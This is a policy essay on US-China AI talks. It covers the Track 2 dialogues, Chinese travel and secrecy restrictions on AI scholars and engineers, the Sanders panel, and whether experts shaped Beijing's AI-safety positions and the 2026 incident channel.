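The more suspicious commentators whom Asia Times described in July expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks, and it did. They also expected tighter controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, which would fit the poor sales of the H200. Their claim that the Americans agreed to talk because they feared losing their lead is weaker. Bessent has said that the United States can talk because it is ahead, though neither he nor the commentators are neutral.

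George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, called the New York session a success because both sides had committed to another. He told Lim and Kok that China regards America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, and that sensitive subjects such as distillation and AI weapons could wait until there was more trust. The talks have been going well if success means agreeing to meet again, but talks judged that way can go on for a long time without reaching the hard subjects.

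Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, proposes that the governments next discuss one of those subjects, what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has also shown interest in testing before release. A shared rule would apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as to OpenAI, and could delay or block their products. If the two governments discuss such a rule, China will for the first time be able to offer a concession that could hurt its own companies, and its negotiators will have to decide whether to ask for chips in return.

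## How freely Chinese participants can speak

Since early 2025, Chinese authorities have made it harder for the engineers who build AI systems to go abroad, although any rule on releasing those systems would need their advice. University scholars, who make up much of the Chinese side in unofficial talks, need several layers of permission to meet foreigners. There are also obstacles on the American side, including visa refusals and public suspicion of anyone who speaks alongside a Chinese expert.

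### Getting permission to meet

In December 2019, Peking University's School of International Studies set out its procedure for conferences with foreign guests. A professor has to notify the school in September of the year before the conference, then apply six months ahead with a guest list, biographies and an agenda. Preparations can't begin until the Ministry of Education approves. In principle the school doesn't invite serving foreign officials, military officers, diplomats posted in China, or current or retired politicians. Exceptions need a separate request to the university and the ministry, which makes it hard to hold Track 1.5 talks on campus.

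CISS has its offices at Tsinghua, where an application to hold an international conference goes through the department and the university's international office to a higher authority, according to the university's procedure. A conference counts as "major" if a current or former foreign vice minister attends, or if it touches on core national interests or highly sensitive questions. Colin Kahl, who has led the American side of CISS's dialogue with Brookings, is a former undersecretary of defense, so a meeting he attended in Beijing would probably be major. Kahl says in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar, that the group has met in third countries, and the rules for major conferences may be one reason.

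Travelling to a third country takes paperwork too. Under the Peking University school's travel procedure, also from 2019, a scholar needs an invitation on the host's headed paper and signatures from the school's administrative head and the head of its Party committee. The school announces the trip internally for five working days, and university offices may need several more weeks. A scholar attending an event from 3 to 5 January can be away only from 2 January to 6 or 7 January. That leaves little time for the extra meetings and unplanned dinners where people tend to speak more openly.

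The rules also apply to video calls. In August 2020 Peking University told staff and students to apply at least 15 days before joining an online conference organised by foreigners. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2020) saw this as a serious threat to academic freedom. Times Higher Education's *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020) reported that scholars in mainland China said it was not a major change, because similar rules already covered meetings in person.

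Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University, has proposed relaxing the rules on meeting foreigners. He sent the proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's main political advisory body, where he sits on the standing committee. South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'* quotes him as saying that some institutes require approval from two people before an expert can meet a foreigner, and a detailed report afterwards. They also forbid meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year. This limit would be particularly damaging to Track 2 talks, which depend on the same people getting to know each other over many meetings.

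Practice varies between institutions and over time. The British Council has described State Council guidance that let universities set their own plans for academic travel without asking the government first. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) reports that some tighter rules were side effects of domestic policies, such as the anti-corruption campaign, rather than attempts to discourage foreign contact. It also reports that political and security concerns had added new constraints, which many Chinese scholars in the social sciences and humanities were unhappy with.

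### Secrets and exit bans

A scholar with permission to attend still has to judge what is safe to say. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires people with access to secrets to get approval before leaving China. It also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data that bear on national security and interests, wording broad enough to worry a scholar who wants to share an unpublished test result.

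The Data Security Law of 2021 could slow the response to an AI accident. It forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval. A Chinese company whose servers recorded an attack by runaway AI agents couldn't lawfully send those records to the FBI until a Chinese authority agreed.

On 15 September 2026, five days before the New York talks, the State Council's new exit and entry rules gave the government another way to stop people from leaving China. Zhou (2026) explains in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a law firm's guide, that government departments may bar citizens from leaving if those citizens break technology export rules and could endanger industrial or technological security. Such a ban has no fixed time limit. Citizens who endanger national security while abroad can lose the right to travel for six months to three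 years after they return.

Officials must normally give people written notice of a ban and the reasons for it. They can withhold notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might discover the ban only at the airport. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases would show outsiders how far the rules reach. A cautious engineer may not want to risk a ban, even if the rules turn out to be narrower than they look.

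### Travel curbs on AI staff

The best-known reports concern particular people and companies, and nearly all rely on unnamed sources. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The authorities feared the travellers would reveal confidential information or Washington would detain them for leverage, as Beijing believes happened when Canada arrested a Huawei executive in 2018. The White House and the Chinese State Council's press office did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Taipei Times (2025).

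Chinese authorities advised AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States but did not formally ban them from going. GZERO Media (2025) reported that the advice came from officials in technology centres, including Beijing and Shanghai. People who travelled anyway had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology publication, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

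The next year the authorities moved from giving advice to requiring approval. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official permission before any trip abroad. Some engineers had previously only had to report their plans. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg report, says officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) attributes the measures to the exit and entry administration of the Ministry of Public Security, which would make them government policy and not just caution by employers.

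Noqta's *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that some staff had handed over their passports. The text in ThePrint mentions confiscated passports only at state-owned enterprises, so Noqta's claim is weak evidence of new confiscations at DeepSeek.

On 28 September, three days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA says in its summary that two sources knew of agencies telling several specialists about the family rule. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk notes that the rule is not a total ban and that it is unclear how many families it covers. If the report is right, an engineer who speaks too freely abroad could now put a spouse's career or a child's holiday at risk.

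Officials have said very little about this. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving while it investigated the company's sale to Meta. When a reporter asked the spokesperson Lin Jian to confirm this, he replied "I'm not familiar with that" and referred them to the "competent authorities", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2026* (2026). Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reported his answer inside China, so the subject was not taboo. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May.

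Chinese officials do sometimes deny reports outright. On 22 May 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission said it had never required technology companies to refuse foreign investment (gmt8press, *National Development and Reform Commission*, 2026). Lin's much weaker answer and the new exit rules make the travel reports fairly credible, though the number of people affected is still unknown.

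### What people can say in public

Criticism of the United States carries little risk, and Chinese institutions translate it for foreigners. CGAIG, the Fudan centre, published an English-language attack on American laboratories for joining forces against Chinese competitors. Calls for cooperation are also safe, at least while Xi himself makes them.

Chinese experts can criticise Chinese laboratories within limits. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan has criticised them over missing safety evaluations, and the testing group Fangcun AI has criticised DeepSeek over its newest model. Neither is known to have been penalised. Both criticisms were technical, and regulators had also been asking companies for safety tests.

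Jia shows how a well-placed scholar can criticise government policy. *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories* (Jia, 2021) opens with Xi's remark that openness brings progress and seclusion leads to backwardness, then criticises restrictions that some departments had imposed in recent years. Its title borrows a phrase that the Party uses for its propaganda abroad. Anyone defending the restrictions therefore has to argue against Xi's words and a goal that the Party has set. After Jia made the proposal public, Pekingnology translated it for foreign readers in *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control to encourage non-govt efforts*. Jia was allowed to complain but did not get the change he wanted, and the rules for AI specialists have since become stricter.

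Military AI is more dangerous to discuss. Chinese scholars have called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for military talks with Washington. But when Qi Haotian, for example, describes the race for military AI, he uses American efforts as examples. A scholar who criticised a particular Chinese weapon would be discussing a secret programme, and could break the law even if the remark was mild and accurate.

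Criticising Xi is riskier still, even in private. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, after he made critical remarks about the economy and Xi in a private chat group. The remarks were not about AI, but other scholars would have noticed that a private chat had not protected him.

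Online, scholars have to consider both censors and other users. Internet rules in force since March 2020 ban content that endangers national security, reveals state secrets or damages the nation's honour and interests. Nationalist users can also attack people for saying things the rules allow. Pekingnology's *Henry Huiyao Wang on 5 ways China can attract US students* reports that users vilified Wang, the head of a Beijing think tank, as a traitor in 2019 for proposing to help a few foreigners settle in China. A scientist who publicly agreed with Anthropic about slowing down AI development could expect similar treatment.

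### The same arguments in English and Chinese

Americans would have good reason to discount what Chinese experts tell them if those experts said something different at home. Xiao's *Foreign Policy* essay can be checked directly for such differences because CISS published her English text and a Chinese translation on the same page. The two versions match closely, and the Chinese one keeps her criticism of Beijing, though it is a little gentler in places.

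| English original | Chinese translation |
|---|---|
| Beijing's silence leaves many agenda items "to be shaped by the United States" | The United States shapes them "to some extent" (在一定程度上) |
| It is "remarkable" that the two powers went two years without official AI talks | The gap has "attracted the world's attention" (备受世界关注) |
| The first area for cooperation is misuse "by nonstate actors" | The first area is misuse of AI technology (对人工智能技术的滥用) |

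The first two changes soften a criticism. The third could matter more in a negotiation, because a Chinese reader could take "misuse" to include American intelligence agencies' use of AI. But the translation mentions non-state actors in the next paragraph, so the third change may only be a translator's shortcut.

The Chinese version keeps in full Xiao's request that researchers be able to meet without risking their later travel. She doesn't say which government might restrict that travel. An American would probably think first of visas, while a DeepSeek engineer reading the Chinese version three months after Bloomberg's report might think of the Ministry of Public Security.

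Zeng Yi has also been consistent. He was at least as blunt on Capitol Hill in April as he had been with a *People's Daily* commentator two months earlier. Xue Lan's views changed more, and by July he expected less of the United States. All three are prominent and their institutions want foreign contacts, so they may not be typical of Chinese participants.

### The Sanders panel

Xue and Zeng joined Bernie Sanders's panel by video on the evening of 29 April 2026 in Washington, when it was 7 a.m. the next day in Beijing. They appeared with Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), the livestreamed event lasted about 75 minutes.

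Zeng went well beyond official policy. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he defends a public statement against building superintelligence and says that he, Xue and Tegmark all support it. No Chinese leader has asked developers to stop short of superintelligence. Zeng argues that nobody has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping such a system safe. He also doubts that anyone can prove an AI system completely safe, and cites Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that some mathematical questions have no general method of solution. The analogy is loose, because engineers can still prove useful facts about particular programs.

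Xue kept closer to official language when Sanders asked how China regulates AI. He said the government was trying to balance innovation and safety, preferred quick rules that it could revise later, and avoided heavy punishment except where the public faced clear danger. He also admitted that the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there", but did not list them. Zeng praised new Chinese rules on humanlike chatbots for children. In the remarks that Pekingnology collected, neither criticises a Chinese company by name or attacks American chip controls, although attacking the controls would have been safe in China.

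Many Americans cared more about who was speaking. Fox News said Sanders was facing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* described the guests as closely linked to the Communist Party. Both guests do have links to the state, having served on the committee that wrote China's AI governance principles. But this doesn't show that their technical arguments were wrong, and Tegmark and Krueger gave similar warnings.

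The Washington Post called Sanders's approach a dangerous fantasy and noted that the two guests had argued for involving the United Nations. Xue did mention UN bodies, but he called the international effort they are part of fragmented and not effective enough. Scott Bessent wrote on social media that the real threat was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. About two weeks later, he announced that the two governments would talk about AI.

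Sanders replied that if Trump could meet with Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Responsible Statecraft, an American publication sympathetic to diplomacy, focused on the panel's warnings and its hopes for the coming summit.

Xue's institute, I-AIIG, was proud of the event and published two accounts of it. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) presented it on 6 May as a joint warning, and the second account appeared a week later, on the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. Both are in English, so they are better evidence of what Tsinghua wanted foreigners to know than of Chinese opinion. Xue doesn't seem to have suffered for taking part. The *People's Daily* interviewed him in July 2026, and on 2 December 2026 he moderated the Hong Kong panel at which Gao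 Wen spoke.

### Limits on the American side

The panel met by video, so Xue and Zeng didn't need American visas, which Chinese scholars can't be sure of getting. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that the United States had cancelled or begun reviewing the visas of about 30 Chinese social scientists, heads of institutes and policy experts over the previous year. In 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology.

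An unusually frank essay on Aisixiang, a Chinese academic website, objects to the visa cancellations. It says that some Chinese scholars report to their government after visiting the United States, and that some American experts likewise report to theirs. It argues that this is useful because each government learns how the other thinks. The argument is persuasive for conversations about policy, but it would not reassure an American company whose engineer had explained an unpublished technique to a visitor.

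Company employees face problems at the border as well. In February 2026 Beijing complained that American officers had held some Chinese company staff for almost 60 hours and then deported them (Wang, 2026, *China urges US to end groundless interrogations of Chinese personnel*). This is the Chinese government's account, and Beijing didn't say that the staff worked in AI. Still, the complaint gives some support to the fear behind the 2025 travel advice.

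Americans who work with Chinese colleagues also face scrutiny. In April 2026 Beijing criticised the House select committee on China for setting up a "whistleblower" email address where academics could report research partnerships, according to Xinhua's *China denounces US move to sabotage bilateral normal sci-tech exchanges, cooperation* (2026). An American professor planning a joint safety test might reasonably wonder whether a colleague would report it. The Entity List is a more formal obstacle to exchanging technical material with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

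Americans can criticise their government's China policy far more freely than Chinese scholars can criticise Beijing's, as the argument over the panel showed. But for a Chinese scientist deciding whether to attend a meeting in San Francisco, the two governments' combined restrictions matter most, because the trip requires both permission to leave China and an American visa.

### Do Chinese participants only repeat official lines?

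People who have taken part in the talks describe discussions that went beyond reciting policy. In the webinar, Brookings' Chinese guests recalled discussing how military AI identifies targets, what data it learns from and whether it complies with international law. Dong Ting, who joined a working group on terminology in September 2023, said the participants kept coming back to the basic question of which risks were new and which were old cybersecurity problems that AI made worse. Xiao admitted that tension between the two countries had limited their progress.

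These speakers helped run the dialogue or took part in it, and their funder opened the webinar, so they had reasons to present it favorably. The Geopolitechs essay is less flattering and describes a Chinese side more interested in chips and content rules than in catastrophe. Beijing and Chinese companies both care about chips and content rules, so raising them doesn't prove that anyone was following instructions.

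Better evidence against the claim is that influential Chinese experts privately told Matt Sheehan and a colleague they were interested in a slower pace of development, even though no Chinese leader had said anything similar.

Official control probably affects who attends more than what they say. Universities decide which scholars can go, and the security authorities decide which engineers can. For meetings in the United States, American visa officers narrow the group further. An American who meets Chinese professors in Singapore learns what those professors think, but very little about the views of DeepSeek's senior engineers, some of whom may not have been allowed to come.

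Participants can still learn a lot by choosing their questions carefully. A Chinese engineer who can't safely say whether the leadership takes loss of control seriously may be able to explain how a published shutdown test works, where it fails and how to improve it. An American can then check the answer by running the test.

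## Whether the advocates change policy

In 2026, Chinese policy moved toward what supporters of dialogue wanted. Xi spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, and Beijing agreed to regular talks with Washington and an incident channel, which is close to what Xiao Qian and Xue Lan had recommended. The supporters may have persuaded the government, or the leaders may have had their own reasons to talk and let the experts speak because their advice was convenient. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because in both cases experts recommend a policy and the government later adopts it.

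### How advice reaches officials

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials understand it. Scholars, companies and journalists argue about what to do, and ministries turn some of these ideas into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between layers.

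Outsiders have influenced China's AI rules in two cases. The technology company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes", and regulators put it in the title of their 2022 rules. Academics and journalists wrote about the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery riders, and the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers. The second case is especially good evidence of influence, because regulators began those rules to control how news spreads and didn't need to mention delivery riders.

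Both cases concern domestic regulation, where Sheehan found unusually lively debate because the questions were technical and new. Even in that debate, few people went against the Party's ideology. In 2023 Xi seemed to leave the details of AI rules to others. Relations with the United States are more sensitive, and Xi agreed to the 2026 dialogue himself, so scholars probably have less room to change policy on it.

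The least visible way for experts to reach officials is through an internal report (内参), a short paper that a think tank or university submits to them instead of publishing. A leader who likes it may write an instruction on it, which is a considerable success for the author. Outsiders rarely see these reports, so the best evidence of influence is usually secret.

Some experts brief leaders in person. Gao Wen, the laboratory director who said in December 2026 that "development is paramount", led the Politburo's first study session on AI. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) notes that Gao also co-wrote a 2021 paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. The paper warned that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". By 2024 Gao was describing such AI as a distant possibility. His advice to leaders may have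 changed along with his stated views.

Other experts help to write official texts. The Cyberspace Administration often uses scholars from other ministries' think tanks when it drafts AI rules. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021. Sometimes officials choose the subject before they consult experts. According to the Carnegie Endowment, regulators who had become worried about deepfakes assigned policy analysts and technical organisations to study possible rules. Experts consulted in this way may shape a rule without having persuaded anyone that it was needed.

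Think tanks that host foreigners can also tell officials what Americans fear and what they might accept. Yao Xu, secretary-general of the Fudan centre CGAIG, says think tanks connect policymakers with the people they consult. "China's policymaking process isn't a black box," Yao said in the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026). An industry representative told the same reporter that heated debate had broken out at meetings on AI standards.

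Yao runs a think tank and has an interest in saying that think tanks matter, but the claim fits the 2023 generative AI rules, which regulators softened after scholars and companies objected. It is less convincing for diplomacy. The Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules for comment, so anyone could compare them with the final version, but no ministry publishes its negotiating position this way.

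### Fourteen rounds between CISS and Brookings

The dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution is the longest-running attempt to influence both governments on AI and security. At a January 2025 Brookings webinar, Xiao recalled that the Americans approached Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, after a forum in July 2019. The first round followed that October, and CISS had counted 14 rounds by June 2026. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the dialogue, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 China Focus essay by a former Fudan researcher.

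Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, worried about an arms race. He thought each side might skip safety work if it believed the other didn't understand how AI could fail. So before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos describing how AI systems go wrong. They kept the talks private for the first few years and left time for dinners, which Meserole considers an important reason they came to trust each other.

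Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, wrote imaginary crises for the group to discuss. She left out which country's system had failed so that neither side would start by defending its own government. Her first set included one involving AI and nuclear weapons. Later, in person, Chinese and American experts played war games on the same team, trying to stop an AI mistake from widening a conventional war. The Chinese side also wrote some of the scenarios, and Schneider learned what each side feared most from the differences between their scenarios.

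Lu Chuanying didn't expect the methods of the time to produce artificial general intelligence, while Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely divided about it. According to CISS, more recent Track 2 talks have covered loss of control and the use of AI to make biological weapons, so the agenda has moved well beyond AI's use on the battlefield.

The main joint publication is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Xiao said they took encouragement from the five main nuclear powers, which had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Dong Ting described using a term such as "meaningful human control" to find out why the two sides understood a risk differently, even when they couldn't agree on a definition.

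A shared glossary would help officials describe an accident quickly, but only if someone in government adopts it. The China Focus essay complains that the definitions have no way to reach the American standards agency NIST for use in its work. It suggests that NIST and TC260, its rough Chinese counterpart for AI safety standards, each appoint someone to stay in touch with Track 2 participants.

### Did the dialogue prepare the nuclear statement?

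The strongest claim for the dialogue concerns the promise Xi and Biden made in Lima in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In the Brookings webinar two months later, Colin Kahl said that the two teams had found they agreed on this aim, and that "we're proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the dialogue caused the statement. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

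The timing is consistent with the advocates having influenced policy. The group had discussed AI and nuclear weapons before Lima, and the glossary appeared less than three months before the meeting there. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never before made a statement like the one in Lima, so something had changed in Beijing.

The wording also matches. Kahl spoke of keeping "humans in control of nuclear launch decisions", and the presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This doesn't prove much, because the phrases are so simple that two groups could easily arrive at them separately.

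The American government also had the idea before Lima. Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when its 2022 nuclear review adopted the principle, so he may have brought it from the government into the dialogue. A year before Lima, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House wanted to talk to Beijing about limits on AI in nuclear command. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended the same subject as an early target for official talks, but by then it was a fairly obvious choice.

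CISS claims less credit than its American partners do. The introduction to its June 2026 collection mentions the 14 rounds, each side's research reports and three reports on terminology, but not the Lima agreement. Sun Chenghao's essay in the same collection credits the agreement to the two presidents and calls Track 2 a "supplementary channel". This is only weak evidence against Track 2's influence, since a Chinese scholar would be unwise to claim credit for Xi's decision.

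The dialogue most likely made a small contribution on the Chinese side. Its members could have told officials that the Americans were serious and that the promise was not a trap. But the promise required little of China, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it "did not amount to a formal agreement". Persuading Beijing to accept it would have been much easier than persuading it to accept inspections. An internal CISS report from before November 2024 that recommended the statement would be much better evidence of this contribution than anything the participants have said in public.

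R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) why such evidence is scarce. Governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome of Track 2 talks. Officials can use an idea without saying where they got it. This helps the talks but makes it very hard for participants to prove that the talks mattered.

### Red lines and the meeting at Fudan

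The International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by the American organisation Safe AI Forum, bring together scientists from China and the West and focus more on the technology than CISS and Brookings do. China Focus lists five meetings since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

Andrew Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists attended the first meeting and signed its statement. The statement from the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, proposed five red lines for AI development, including one on AI that copies itself without human help and one on AI that helps to develop weapons. Yao signed again, as did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. According to Sheehan, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the safety commitments at the Seoul summit two months later. This may be the dialogues' most direct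 effect in China, although Zhipu hadn't fulfilled those commitments by late 2025.

Official texts are harder to connect to the meetings. The Shanghai meeting discussed deception in July 2025, and TC260 added deceptive models to its framework the next year. But TC260's experts could have learned about deception from the industry reports they cite. TC260 also only lists dangers, without the limits the scientists had asked for.

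In an October 2023 paper, Yao and Xue joined Western scientists in making a more unusual proposal, that large technology companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If Beijing had adopted that figure, its decision would have been hard to explain without the paper's influence. No national rule in China is known to require such spending.

Researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan on 10 March 2026. They compared how the two countries regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination. Two months later Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue, but nothing published connects that decision to the Fudan meeting. Such a workshop could still help a Chinese official understand American rules before the government talks, even though a summit document wouldn't show it.

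### Comparing the experts' words with the government's

Four ideas appeared in expert texts before Beijing adopted something similar. Each also has another possible source.

| Idea | Earlier expert text | Later official text | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always under human control | Science ministry committee, 2021 | Xi's governance initiative, October 2023 | Xi's own call for "controllable" AI in 2018 |
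| Early warning of dangerous AI | CnAISDA, February 2025 | Politburo study session, April 2025 | Third Plenum wording on biological risks, July 2024 |
| Loss of control and weapons misuse as AI dangers | International Dialogues, March 2024 | TC260 framework, September 2025 | Research and reports by AI companies |
| A channel for AI incidents | Xiao, before the May 2026 summit | Agreement of September 2026 | The American government, which proposed a notification system |

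The first row is the strongest evidence of influence. Xue's committee asked developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and two years later Xi's initiative used almost the same words. But the experts had also borrowed from Xi, who called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018. Both the committee and a group led by Fu Ying put similar language in their 2019 principles. Sheehan thinks the leaders originally meant national security and China's control over the technology. If so, scholars reinterpreted a political phrase to cover machines that might escape human control, and passed that new meaning back to the leadership.

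The evidence in the second row looks stronger in English than in Chinese. The English text of CnAISDA's document calls for scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic AI, which suggests measurable limits. The Chinese text, which Singer and colleagues print in the same appendix, calls only for early warning (预警). The Politburo's call for "risk warning" two months later resembles the Chinese wording, but the Third Plenum had already called for monitoring and early warning of biological dangers. Officials may simply have applied their usual language for emergencies to AI.

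The Brookings roadmap recommended sharing information about AI accidents and near misses, and the Americans later proposed the incident notification system. Xiao may have got what she wanted because her American colleagues persuaded their own government.

### Influence, permission or coincidence

Singer and colleagues make the strongest case that the advocates have influence. They describe Yao, Xue, Fu and others as policy entrepreneurs, people who spend years promoting an idea and looking for a chance to get it adopted. They saw the April 2025 Politburo session as a sign that this group might be affecting the leadership's thinking. But they also thought Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a seat in international discussions. If so, the experts were useful to Beijing whether or not it shared their fears.

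Their proposed test was whether top leaders would take frontier safety seriously at the World AI Conference in July 2025 and make concrete commitments. The result was mixed. There was a proposal for an international organisation, and company pledges became slightly stronger, but the leaders did not say what companies must not build.

The permission explanation is that Beijing lets experts promote dialogue because it already wants one. It fits the limits on travel and meetings, since the authorities could have stopped the CISS dialogue at almost any time. But scientists warned about AI long before the leaders did, so they were not just repeating an official line. CISS and Brookings also held at least two rounds of dialogue between January 2025 and the May 2026 summit, a period in which the governments had no AI talks of their own. Xiao said in the webinar that scholars should prepare while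 governments might not be ready. Beijing tolerated this work, but that is not evidence that anyone senior read the results.

A third possibility is that experts and officials reached similar conclusions separately because they were watching the same technology. Scott Bessent's actions are some evidence of this on the American side. He announced the talks soon after criticising the Capitol Hill panel, so Xue and Zeng Yi are unlikely to have persuaded him. Both governments had seen what new models such as Mythos could do.

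Each explanation leads to different expectations:

- If experts have influence, some unusual proposal of theirs should appear in policy after officials had preferred something else. The softened 2023 rules meet this test, but nothing published about the talks with Washington does so as clearly.
- If they only have permission, they should stop recommending talks when the leadership turns against them. A future suspension of the official dialogue would test this, especially if CISS kept calling in Chinese for its return.
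- If the agreement is a coincidence, officials with no contact with these experts should have reached the same view at about the same time. Dated internal papers from several ministries could show this, but they are unlikely to become public soon.

Most likely, the leadership made AI safety an acceptable subject and experts then helped define it. After the Third Plenum called for AI safety supervision in July 2024, a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in the *People's Daily* about "frontier safety technology" and keeping large models controllable. Sheehan considers this much closer to the language of AI safety researchers than the plenum's own text. The official used the experts' ideas to fill in what the leadership had left vague. The experts probably had much more effect on what Beijing means by AI risk than on its decision to discuss that risk with Trump.

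Matthew Bunn of Harvard describes a similar division in nuclear diplomacy. He says unofficial talks can develop ideas, which governments may accept or reject, but officials need a decision from the top to give them "political cover" to negotiate (Bunn 2025). Xi and Trump provided that cover in May 2026. The advocates' proposals then became more useful, because somebody had to decide what the officials would discuss.

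### Trade officials take over

He Lifeng's team, which spends most of its time on trade, became responsible for much of that work. This probably made it harder for AI experts to be heard, at least at first, because their strongest connections are elsewhere in the government. Xue advised the science ministry, and Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry, which led the 2024 talks for China.

The September meeting in New York was the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. The commerce ministry's account, carried by Global Times, listed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement before mentioning the dialogue on AI. Scientists who want strict tests for new models now have to compete for attention with exporters who want lower tariffs.

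Trade negotiators also don't know the subject well and need help, which gives the experts a chance to influence policy. In the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass called the 2024 government talks "shambolic" because diplomats had not prepared properly and the two sides expected different things from the agenda. CISS and Brookings have spent seven years finding out where their countries disagree. Edelman noted that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, so someone else has to do that work.

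A vice premier now leads the talks, so a scholar who convinces his staff that a particular test is worth having may get the idea further than would have been possible in 2024. The incident channel is a good opportunity because trade officials can't decide alone which technical signs would identify a runaway AI agent. They could put people from CISS or the Shanghai AI Laboratory in the working group that writes the procedures. If the government published a list of the group's members, outsiders could see which experts it had asked for help.
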